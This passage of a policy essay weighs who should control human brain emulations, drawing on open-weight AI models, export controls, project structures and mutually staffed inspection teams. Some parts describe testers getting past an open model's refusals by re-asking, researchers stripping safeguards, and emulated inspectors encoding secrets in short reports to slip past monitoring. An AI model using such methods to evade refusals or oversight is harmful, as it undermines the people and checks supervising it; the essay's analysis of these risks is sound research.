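| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | private benchmarks | roughly 8 to 10 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly in general ability. Even a few months can mean a large difference in ability, as the four-month gap in May was about as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when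 it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Even a gap of this length could be decisive for emulation. In the earlier example for 2046, a leader with a six-month head start made its emulations six times cheaper to run.

### What people could do with the downloads

The open models' safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

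In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users as updates. An attacker who can read a fix can identify the flaw and exploit it on every computer that hasn't been updated. This weakens the 2024 judgement that open models add little risk here, because someone with $1,000 may no longer need much skill.

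How much risk open-weight models add is still uncertain. Closed models of similar ability had been available for months, though their developers could watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, still treats marginal risk as the right test and finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what was already available. AISI and Epoch AI were also measuring what the models can do, not how often people use them to commit crimes. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, could point to real victims of fake images.

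Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can.

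### China's draft export rules

The best open models come from China, so its government can influence whether there will be more of them. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the commerce ministry wants to prevent loss of control over technologies and their "improper proliferation". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

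Other large models would face restrictions if they met any one of three conditions. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, lists these as 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for ability. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The open versions of all three would escape the controls because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the size limit, but it is closed and gets no exemption. The rules would therefore be stricter for a closed model than for one that anyone can download, which makes some sense because downloaded weights can't be recalled.

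Governments can still try to restrict models that haven't been released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some of them would need a licence. It adds that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Trivium China, a research firm, the US government is also moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models in the United States.

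A government that wanted to control human templates would also have to act before publication. But it couldn't use a size limit, because human brains are all roughly the same size and a weapons designer's template would look much like a poet's.

### Have open weights spread power?

Open models have given buyers much cheaper choices. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In an older pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, and some of the difference may come from more efficient design rather than openness.

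Open weights also protect users from losing access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government. Early in July the same bulletin reported that the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. A foreign company running an open model on its own machines could have kept working throughout.

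But open weights haven't spread ownership of the machines, and Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2024 that they probably wouldn't. Over the next two years, the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute grew, while open models improved greatly. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When computing is that scarce, its owners can charge more for it whichever model their customers run, as in the earlier example of free software on one firm's machines.

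Seger and colleagues expected open release to give more people control over how AI is used, but to do much less to spread influence over the most advanced research, which takes money, chips and specialists. This prediction has held up fairly well. Users can adapt a Chinese open-weight model to their own purposes, but they depend on a few companies, and perhaps on Beijing's permission, for the next model.

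### What carries over to emulation

A published template would be as hard to recall as published weights. Meta tried to restrict who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights soon became available to almost anyone. A template might also stay useful for longer, so releasing one could do more lasting good or harm. Newer AI models overtake an open one within months, whereas an emulation of a good contract lawyer could still do good work after ten years in storage, once she had caught up on the law.

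Copying would also be cheap in both cases, but running the copies would be expensive. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for about $55 an hour at the October 2026 price. A small company can afford that, and one set of chips can serve many customers. By the earlier estimate, a human emulation would need a thousand times as many chips, so a leaked template would at first be useful to far fewer people than an open AI model is.

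That difference might last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best AI models from a year or less earlier. AI developers can use any design that gives good answers, but an emulation has to preserve whatever makes it a copy of a particular person, so engineers would have less freedom to shrink it. The owners of large data centres could therefore keep their advantage longer with emulation than with AI, which would make publishing templates a weaker defence against capture.

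### Where the comparison breaks down

**Consent.** Unlike an AI model, a template comes from a person who can refuse to have it published. If she agrees and changes her mind ten years later, she can't take it back, and thousands of copies may be running, each with a memory of having agreed. The copies' own refusals might protect them no better than DeepSeek's did, since anyone who can restart a copy from its saved state can ask again. This is a strong reason not to publish templates without the person's permission, and a reason for caution even with it. It favours leaving the decision to her rather than to a central owner, who might also ignore her wishes. It is no objection to publishing the software that runs emulations.

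**Moral standing.** Few people are confident that today's AI models can be harmed, but a faithful copy of a human mind would have a much stronger claim. This changes the calculation of marginal risk. Criminals could write malicious software before open models existed, so the models only add to an old problem. Nobody has ever been able to run a stolen human mind, so at first all the harm to the copies would be new. (Compared with leaving the template with an abusive company, the added harm would be smaller.)

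One of the main benefits of open weights is that researchers can remove a model's safeguards, alter its internals and see how it behaves. Doing the same to a published template would mean experimenting on a person. An emulation's moral standing is therefore a reason to restrict access to templates and let outsiders examine the emulation software instead.

Each new human template needs a living donor or a well-preserved brain, as well as a scan that might cost tens of billions of dollars, whereas a company that wants to compete with GLM-5.3 needs data, chips and engineers but no particular person. The need for donors and scans makes control easier for a government, which can inspect the few laboratories able to make scans. It also makes a monopoly harder to break, because rivals can't create an emulation by training a model on public data. People who fear capture therefore have more reason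 to want independent groups to hold templates from different donors than to want open weights. But they would have to choose the donors carefully, because a template contains everything its donor knows, while an AI developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training.

**Wages.** Starting another copy of GLM-5.3 may slightly lower the price of coding, but it doesn't make the other copies poorer. Emulations would have to live on what they earn. If the price of their work fell by the same percentage as the price drop from Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an emulation earning $50 an hour would earn $1.12. Buyers would gain, as they do from cheap AI, so the record of open models makes free copying look better than it would be for emulations. This supports limiting copying or giving emulations a share of the proceeds. It is a weaker argument for a single owner, who could limit copying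 and keep the proceeds.

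## Are there workable positions between one owner and everyone?

Someone has to enforce a limit on copying, but it needn't be a company or agency that owns everything. A government could license several competing projects. Developers could publish some parts of the technology and guard the rest. Rival countries could inspect each other's computers, using emulations as inspectors. No option deals equally well with capture, theft and wages.

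### One project or several

The closest existing analysis is about AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI.

Merging Western companies' projects would reduce the competition that tempts them to neglect safety. But competitors also expose each other's faults, and they make safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project has fewer systems to defend but attracts more serious attacks.

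Merging projects would more clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and little reason to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would be a mistake for these reasons, but says this conclusion could easily be wrong, for example if governments can secure one project but not several.

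Most of the argument about power carries over to emulation. A single project could choose a template with a hidden allegiance, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. Having several projects would also let volunteers compare how each one treats its emulations, and projects would have reason to compete for a very productive person. This competition helps her only before the scan, because her copies can't move to a rival unless the owner releases the file.

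Secrecy suffers more with several projects. If five projects each have a 2% chance a year of leaking the emulation software, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is 64%, compared with 10% for a single project with a yearly risk of 1%. The extra attacks on the single project would cancel that advantage only if they raised its yearly risk to almost 10%. Templates are different, because a thief who robs one of the five projects gets only the templates of that project's people.

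Competition among owners lowers prices without helping the emulations. In the earlier example, where a day's work costs $10 to provide, the price would fall from $55 with one owner to $25 with five, and the five could keep all of the $15 above cost.

The market may not support five owners. Forethought notes that a second project has an incentive to enter if revenue is more than double the cost of developing AGI. That test slightly overstates the incentive, because competition cuts prices. The sole owner in the example makes $2,025 a day before paying for scans and software. If those cost each owner $1,000 a day, two owners would make only $900 each before paying for them, so the second would stay out. At $600 a day, two owners could cover their costs but three could not. With human scans costing tens of billions of dollars, governments might have to pay for additional projects or share the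 scanners.

Intermediate positions would also have to keep the leader from getting too far ahead of its rivals. Forethought suggests requiring a leading AI project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Human templates have no obvious weaker version to sell, but emulation software does, so a government could require the leader to license each version of its software once it has one that is twice as efficient.

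In the earlier example for 2046, the leader cut the cost of running its emulations to a sixth within six months. If its copies cost $10 a day, a rival's would cost $60, which is more than the $55 a sole owner would charge, so the rival would have to close. Under the licensing rule, the rival's cost would never exceed $20. The rival could run about 23 copies against the leader's 33. But the rule is only a policy, and a project with enough power could ignore it.

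### Opening some parts and guarding others

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes openness about science, code, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people can use existing software at almost no extra cost.

He worries more about the long run. If everyone has the same methods, the leader has only a small lead and can't pause without being overtaken. His example is a safety measure that takes six months to build after the AI otherwise works. An emulation project might need that long to find out whether its first emulation was in pain or mentally damaged, and in a close race it would lose to a project that didn't check.

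Openness also makes a monopoly less likely, but who gains depends on what is scarce. If hardware is scarce, power goes to whoever owns computers. If the last thing missing is an idea, publication helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which a project needs *k* separate ideas. If a large group has probability *q* of finding each one and a small group has probability *p*, the large group is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely to find them all. Say *q* is 50% and *p* is 10%. With ten ideas to find, the large group is almost 10 million times as likely to succeed. If nine are already public, it is only five times as likely.

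A small group seems less likely to win this way with emulation than with AI, because it would also need a human brain scan.

A project might try to combine the benefits of openness and control by publishing early and closing later. Bostrom thinks early openness does little harm, since most of the information would have spread by the critical time anyway. But a project that can close whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share the benefits. For emulation, closing just before the first success would withhold the software when other groups needed it to prevent capture.

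He suggests that rivals could own shares in each other. Suppose the winner of a two-way race will be worth $100 billion, and each project owns 40% of the other. The winner's original owners get $60 billion and the loser's get $40 billion, so coming first is worth an extra $20 billion instead of $100 billion. Both projects have less reason to cut corners. The shares are worthless, though, if the winner becomes strong enough to ignore the courts.

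Bostrom treats open data much like open code, with an added concern for privacy. That doesn't work for emulation, where the most valuable data is a person. The four parts of the technology need separate treatment:

| Part opened | Concentration risk | Proliferation risk | Can the owner reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning equipment | Falls, because more people can start copy families | Rises little while scans cost billions; cheap scanners would make forced scans easier | Partly; existing scans remain |
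| Software | Falls if other groups have templates and compute | Rises, because stolen templates become usable | No |
| Templates | Falls if they come from many people and others have compute | Rises most, because anyone can run or abuse the person | No |
| Compute | Falls most while hardware is scarce | Rises as hidden copies become affordable | Mostly; owners can stop renting it out |

The case for publishing software is strongest before anyone has a human template, because no template can be stolen yet. Early publication also does the most to stop one group from getting a long head start. The main drawback is the closer race that Bostrom describes. Partial opening protects wages only while either templates or compute stay scarce, because wages would still fall towards subsistence if many people had both.

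### Renting before releasing

An owner can also keep the template and sell the work its copies do. AI companies already sell access in stages. Google offered its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026. Two weeks later it opened access to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Early access for defenders is meant to let governments, hospitals and telecoms companies strengthen their defences before new threats arrive, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

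A company can also sell different versions to different customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic sells the same underlying model more widely as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

An emulation company could likewise rent copies to hospitals and security teams first. Even a two-week head start could be worth a lot if the copies ran much faster than people.

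Renting protects well against theft by customers, because they never receive the file. The company could also notice a customer restarting the same conversation thousands of times to extract a password. But renting gives whoever approves the customers a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now decide who gets the most advanced security tools.

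Governments may want that power too. *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, each approved by the US government. OpenAI warned that this shouldn't become the default. It limited the release at the Trump administration's request, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). A government that approved every customer for emulations could staff its own ministries with them and leave opposition parties with none. Until the emulation company released the template, it could also set prices like any other sole owner.

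### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman proposes a way for hostile countries to enforce an agreement without trusting each other's reports. He imagines two countries, each with a government staffed by copies from a different superorganism, that want to restrict dangerous technology:

1. Each country supplies copies from its own family, and together they form an inspection team.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program designed to protect its members from tampering. All the members check the incoming sights and sounds together.
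3. The team observes and tests everyone covered by the treaty, looking for violations.
4. Each member has a separate way to alert the outside world, so one side's copies can't silence the other's.
5. Messages must be short and public, which leaves little room for codes.
6. Operators regularly return the inspectors to saved states, so they forget any secrets they have seen.

Suppose an emulated inspector may send only one report a day, either "clean" or "violation". To smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key in the simplest code, with one report per bit, she would have to report about 128 violations in less than nine months, and someone would notice. A country could therefore let a rival's emulated inspectors into its weapons laboratories with much less fear of espionage than if they were human.

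An alarm still doesn't prove a violation. If one country's copies report one and the other's deny it, outsiders have two short messages and no evidence, though copies from a third country could help settle the matter. Forgetting also makes slow cheating harder to detect. A data centre that grows by 1% a day doubles in 70 days, but an inspector who remembers nothing from previous days would need a reliable public record to see the change.

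### Who controls the inspectors' computers?

Both countries can read the program, but they can't learn from it what the machine running it does. If the host country controls the building, it might install chips that show the inspectors false pictures, block their alarms or secretly keep their memories. Shulman describes no safeguard for the hardware.

The countries could build the machines together and dismantle a random sample to check for tampering. If the host has altered 10 of 1,000 machines, dismantling 100 gives a 65% chance of finding at least one altered machine, and a 95% chance requires dismantling about 260. This catches only tampering that experts can recognise and that happens before the check.

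The host might also steal the inspectors. They belong to the same family as their country's officials and police, so the host could use a stolen copy to rehearse threats and bribes on the person who effectively runs its rival. A country could send members of another family instead, but it would have to test their loyalty separately.

Joint inspection does little to prevent a single family from capturing a government in the first place, because Shulman starts with one family already staffing each government. If the two families made a deal, nobody else would have an inspector to raise the alarm. Including copies chosen by courts, opposition parties and neutral countries would make such a deal harder. Joint inspection could still help support wages by enforcing a copy limit across borders, though emulations would also need a claim on the proceeds.

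### When a country stays out

As with national limits on copying, a country that refuses to join the treaty could grow faster than its members. Shulman adds that a large enough lead could let that country disarm the others. How quickly it gains such a lead depends on how much the treaty slows its members' growth.

Suppose the outsider's economy starts with 20% of world output and doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's earlier growth model. If the treaty allows almost no emulation and the members' economies double every 16 years, the outsider's economy would match theirs combined in just over three years. If the treaty bans only secret armies, forced copying and dangerous changes to minds, the members' economies might double every two years. Catching up would then take the outsider 12 years, or 40 if it started with 1% of world output.

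The members could use that time to withhold chips from the outsider, or to threaten it while they were still stronger. They could also offer it incentives to cooperate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea that governments should develop AGI together. A similar project for emulation could give a reluctant country a share of the income and its own inspectors on the team. The country would still have to believe that the other members would keep paying once they no longer needed its cooperation.

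## Does the choice still matter if AI does the work first?

Licences, shared ownership and inspection teams are worthwhile only if emulations are valuable enough for people to compete for control of them. Hanson's economy of copied lawyers depends on people learning to emulate brains before they can write software that does the same work. Several arguments about who should own emulation also depend on that order, which now looks unlikely.

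### Twenty years behind AI, or one

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

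AI Futures Project's forecasts have swung a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one forecaster's date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November forecast, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's numbers imply.

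So the 2027 forecast for AI could easily be wrong. The prediction that AI will come before emulation is safer, because Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. A five-year delay in AI would close only a quarter of the gap between the two dates.

AI could also make emulation arrive sooner. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI, the one that estimated 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, considers a case in which AI able to do all the thinking exists tomorrow. Even then, the memo allows 3 to 12 months for research on how brain cells change with experience, which uses neurons grown in a dish that need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Most of this has to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months.

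On that schedule, whoever controls the AI would have the first chance to build emulations. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes. A rival with neither the microscopes nor the AI could hardly keep up, even if every neuroscience paper were public.

### When AI sets the wage

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

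The decline in price slows as a given ability gets older, from 75-fold a year at first to less than 5-fold two years later. Other methods give very different rates, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Benchmarks also leave out some of the costs of real work, such as paying a person to check the result, and these costs will probably fall more slowly.

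Even at the slow end of that range, emulations would struggle to compete on price. Suppose AI can do an hour of a contract lawyer's work for $50 in 2030, and the price then falls 3-fold a year for just five years. By 2035 the hour costs about 20 cents. If hardware costs halve every two years, as in the earlier examples, an hour of emulation will cost $50 in about 2046 and 20 cents in about 2062.

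Cheap AI also changes how ownership affects wages. In the earlier example, a day's work sold for 100 − *N* dollars and a copy cost $10 a day to run. The next table adds AI that anyone can hire in any quantity at a fixed price.

| Price of a day's AI work | One owner of emulations | Anyone can copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI available | 45 copies, $55 a day | 90 copies, $10 a day |
| $20 | 80 copies, just under $20 a day | 90 copies, $10 a day |
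| $4 | no copies, $4 a day | no copies, $4 a day |

In the bottom row, ownership of the emulations does not affect wages. A human in the same trade earns $4 a day either way, and a limit on copying emulations would not help her. She would need a limit on AI, or a share of the income from it.

Emulations would also compete with AI for hardware. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so an emulation would have to earn more than all those copies combined to cover the rent on the chips. Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. By the earlier estimate, all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could run only about 800 emulations.

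Other conclusions weaken for the same reason. A leader with thousands of copied engineers has no great advantage over rivals whose AI engineers cost less. Superorganisms can't take over the labour market if employers have little use for human minds. A ruler who wants obedient police could use AI, and would prefer copies of a loyal person only if he trusted that person more than the AI. He might have reason to. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

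### The case that emulations would not compete

The memo estimates that an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run and could think at up to five times human speed. The equivalent of an hour of human thought would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the pay of a senior professional earning $200 an hour. The memo also estimates that an emulation would cost about a million times as much as an AI model to write a 2,000-word document. The gap is very large, although this task favors AI and the memo acknowledges that its comparisons are uneven.

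Engineers might shrink an emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. By one estimate, matching the brain's cognitive work takes about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation needs, so the savings could be large. According to the memo, this imitation would probably work for a few seconds of behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how someone's beliefs change over years. The memo also argues that the result would still be inefficient, because evolution had to build brains from living cells and much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

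The memo also doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Small chemical changes alter people's moods and memories, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be, in effect, drunk or insane. This seems a good reason to distrust the first emulations, but a weaker reason to distrust later ones that had behaved normally for years.

### A long pause on AI

According to the memo, emulation would matter most if governments recognised the danger of advanced AI and stopped its development worldwide. Emulations might then help solve the safety problems before the pause ended. The memo estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for this and, if they would be, a 10% chance that the world could agree on a pause.

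It then asks what spending $100 million on emulation now would achieve. It estimates that the money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. This helps only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed during those few days. If emulation takes *T* months to build and the money saves Δ months, the chance of that is at most

Δ/(*eT*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The memo uses 0.3%, since the timing probably wouldn't be ideal, and supposes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The overall benefit is

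10% × 10% × 0.3% × 10% = 0.0003%

or three in a million. Most of these inputs are guesses. If both 10% chances were really 50%, the answer would be 25 times larger, though still small.

The 12-month timeline also depends on advanced AI doing most of the research. If the pause began before AI could do that, emulation might take decades. Early spending could then save years instead of days, but the pause would also have to last for decades.

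In that world Hanson's assumption would hold, and so would the earlier arguments about wages and capture. But enforcing the pause would probably require inspectors in large data centres, who could also find emulations, so some of the means of central control would exist before the first emulation did.

### What is left to own

**Trusted judgement.** People may want a particular person to make some decisions even if AI could do so more cheaply. Suppose a country keeps an emulation of a respected judge who has died. Ten hours of her thought would cost $548,000 at October 2026 rental prices, which a government could afford for a constitutional case. But if one ministry held the only template, it could put the case to her a hundred times in different words and publish the ruling it liked. If the courts and the opposition also held copies, they could check the ruling. The memo's likely objection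 is that living judges with AI assistants are far cheaper, which is surely right for most cases.

**Survival after death.** Some people would want to live on as emulations even if AI could do their work cheaply, but they would be poorer because they couldn't earn a living. If running an emulation cost $460 a year, as in the earlier projection for 2066, an estate of $23,000 earning 2% above inflation could pay for it indefinitely. A sole provider could charge far more, since its customers' alternative is to stop existing. Competing providers would help only if customers could move their files from one to another.

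If AI did office work for less money, companies would have less reason to mass-produce emulated workers. But a thief who wanted one person's secrets, or someone who enjoyed cruelty, would have as much reason as before to run a copy. There would probably be fewer victims, but there would still be a case for keeping templates out of strangers' hands, even if the copies could earn nothing.

### Parts of a brain are useful too

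A different objection to openness concerns the years before any emulation exists. A critic of brain emulation research argues that it is harmful by default, because AI developers will use its partial results. The argument accepts that a true human emulation could be very valuable, and that it might even be worth the risk. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers will learn to emulate a brain gradually. Some parts are much harder to record or model than others, so nobody will jump from nothing to a complete mind.
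2. Along the way they will produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over weeks, or the tools to make one.
3. An AI developer doesn't need a faithful copy of anybody. It can take the part that learns well, enlarge it and train it for whatever is useful.
4. The result is more capable AI without the human values that made emulation seem safe.
5. Research therefore does harm until it succeeds completely, and it is much more likely to get partway.

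The critic argues that using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would make matters worse, because training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be human. The critic also points to two well-funded groups, Flourish and Astera Neuro, that already hope to find the brain's main algorithms.

This weakens the earlier case for publishing emulation software before anyone has a human template. Early publication protects against a monopoly but also gives AI developers the longest time to use the results. Central control only partly solves this problem. The critic doubts that a project this large could keep its secrets, since staff change employers and even the news that a method works helps others copy it.

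The history of AI gives the argument limited support. The memo lists major advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and the networks used to recognise images. It estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI by about a day for each year until advanced AI arrives. The critic replies that neuroscience has had little to offer so far, and that a project close to success would have much more. That is plausible, but it means we can't learn much about the danger from the past.

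### The reply in favour of mapping

One researcher who commented on the critic's essay agreed that projects aiming at a full human emulation are probably harmful, but defended some connectome mapping. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout. Scientists have already published thousands of studies of small pieces of cortex. A map of the whole brain would add little to them, because a map records a single moment, and learning is a change over time.

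He expects more benefit from mapping the regions that produce innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Laboratories now describe about ten a year in detail, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show researchers which groups to study first and so help them design AI that cares about people.

The critic answers that publishing any connectome would make partial emulations easier to build. Earlier safety research also sped up AI, the critic says, even though the researchers expected it to do more good than harm. The critic adds that work may be safe if it avoids the central workings of intelligence, but it then probably won't explain what makes a very intelligent mind keep its values.

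Modellers could settle part of this by trying to build a learning system from the pieces of mouse cortex already mapped, then testing whether data from a whole brain improves it. If the whole-brain data made no difference, the fear about mapping would look exaggerated. The public fly maps can't be used for this test, because flies have no cortex. A laboratory could map and publish the regions behind innate drives first, and wait for the result before mapping the cortex.

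The defender of mapping imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 with less money. If Lifland and colleagues are right that the first superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, the connectome will come too late to affect it. The hope that mapping will make that AI safer and the fear that mapping will hasten it both depend on AI taking much longer than Lifland and colleagues expect, or on a lasting pause.
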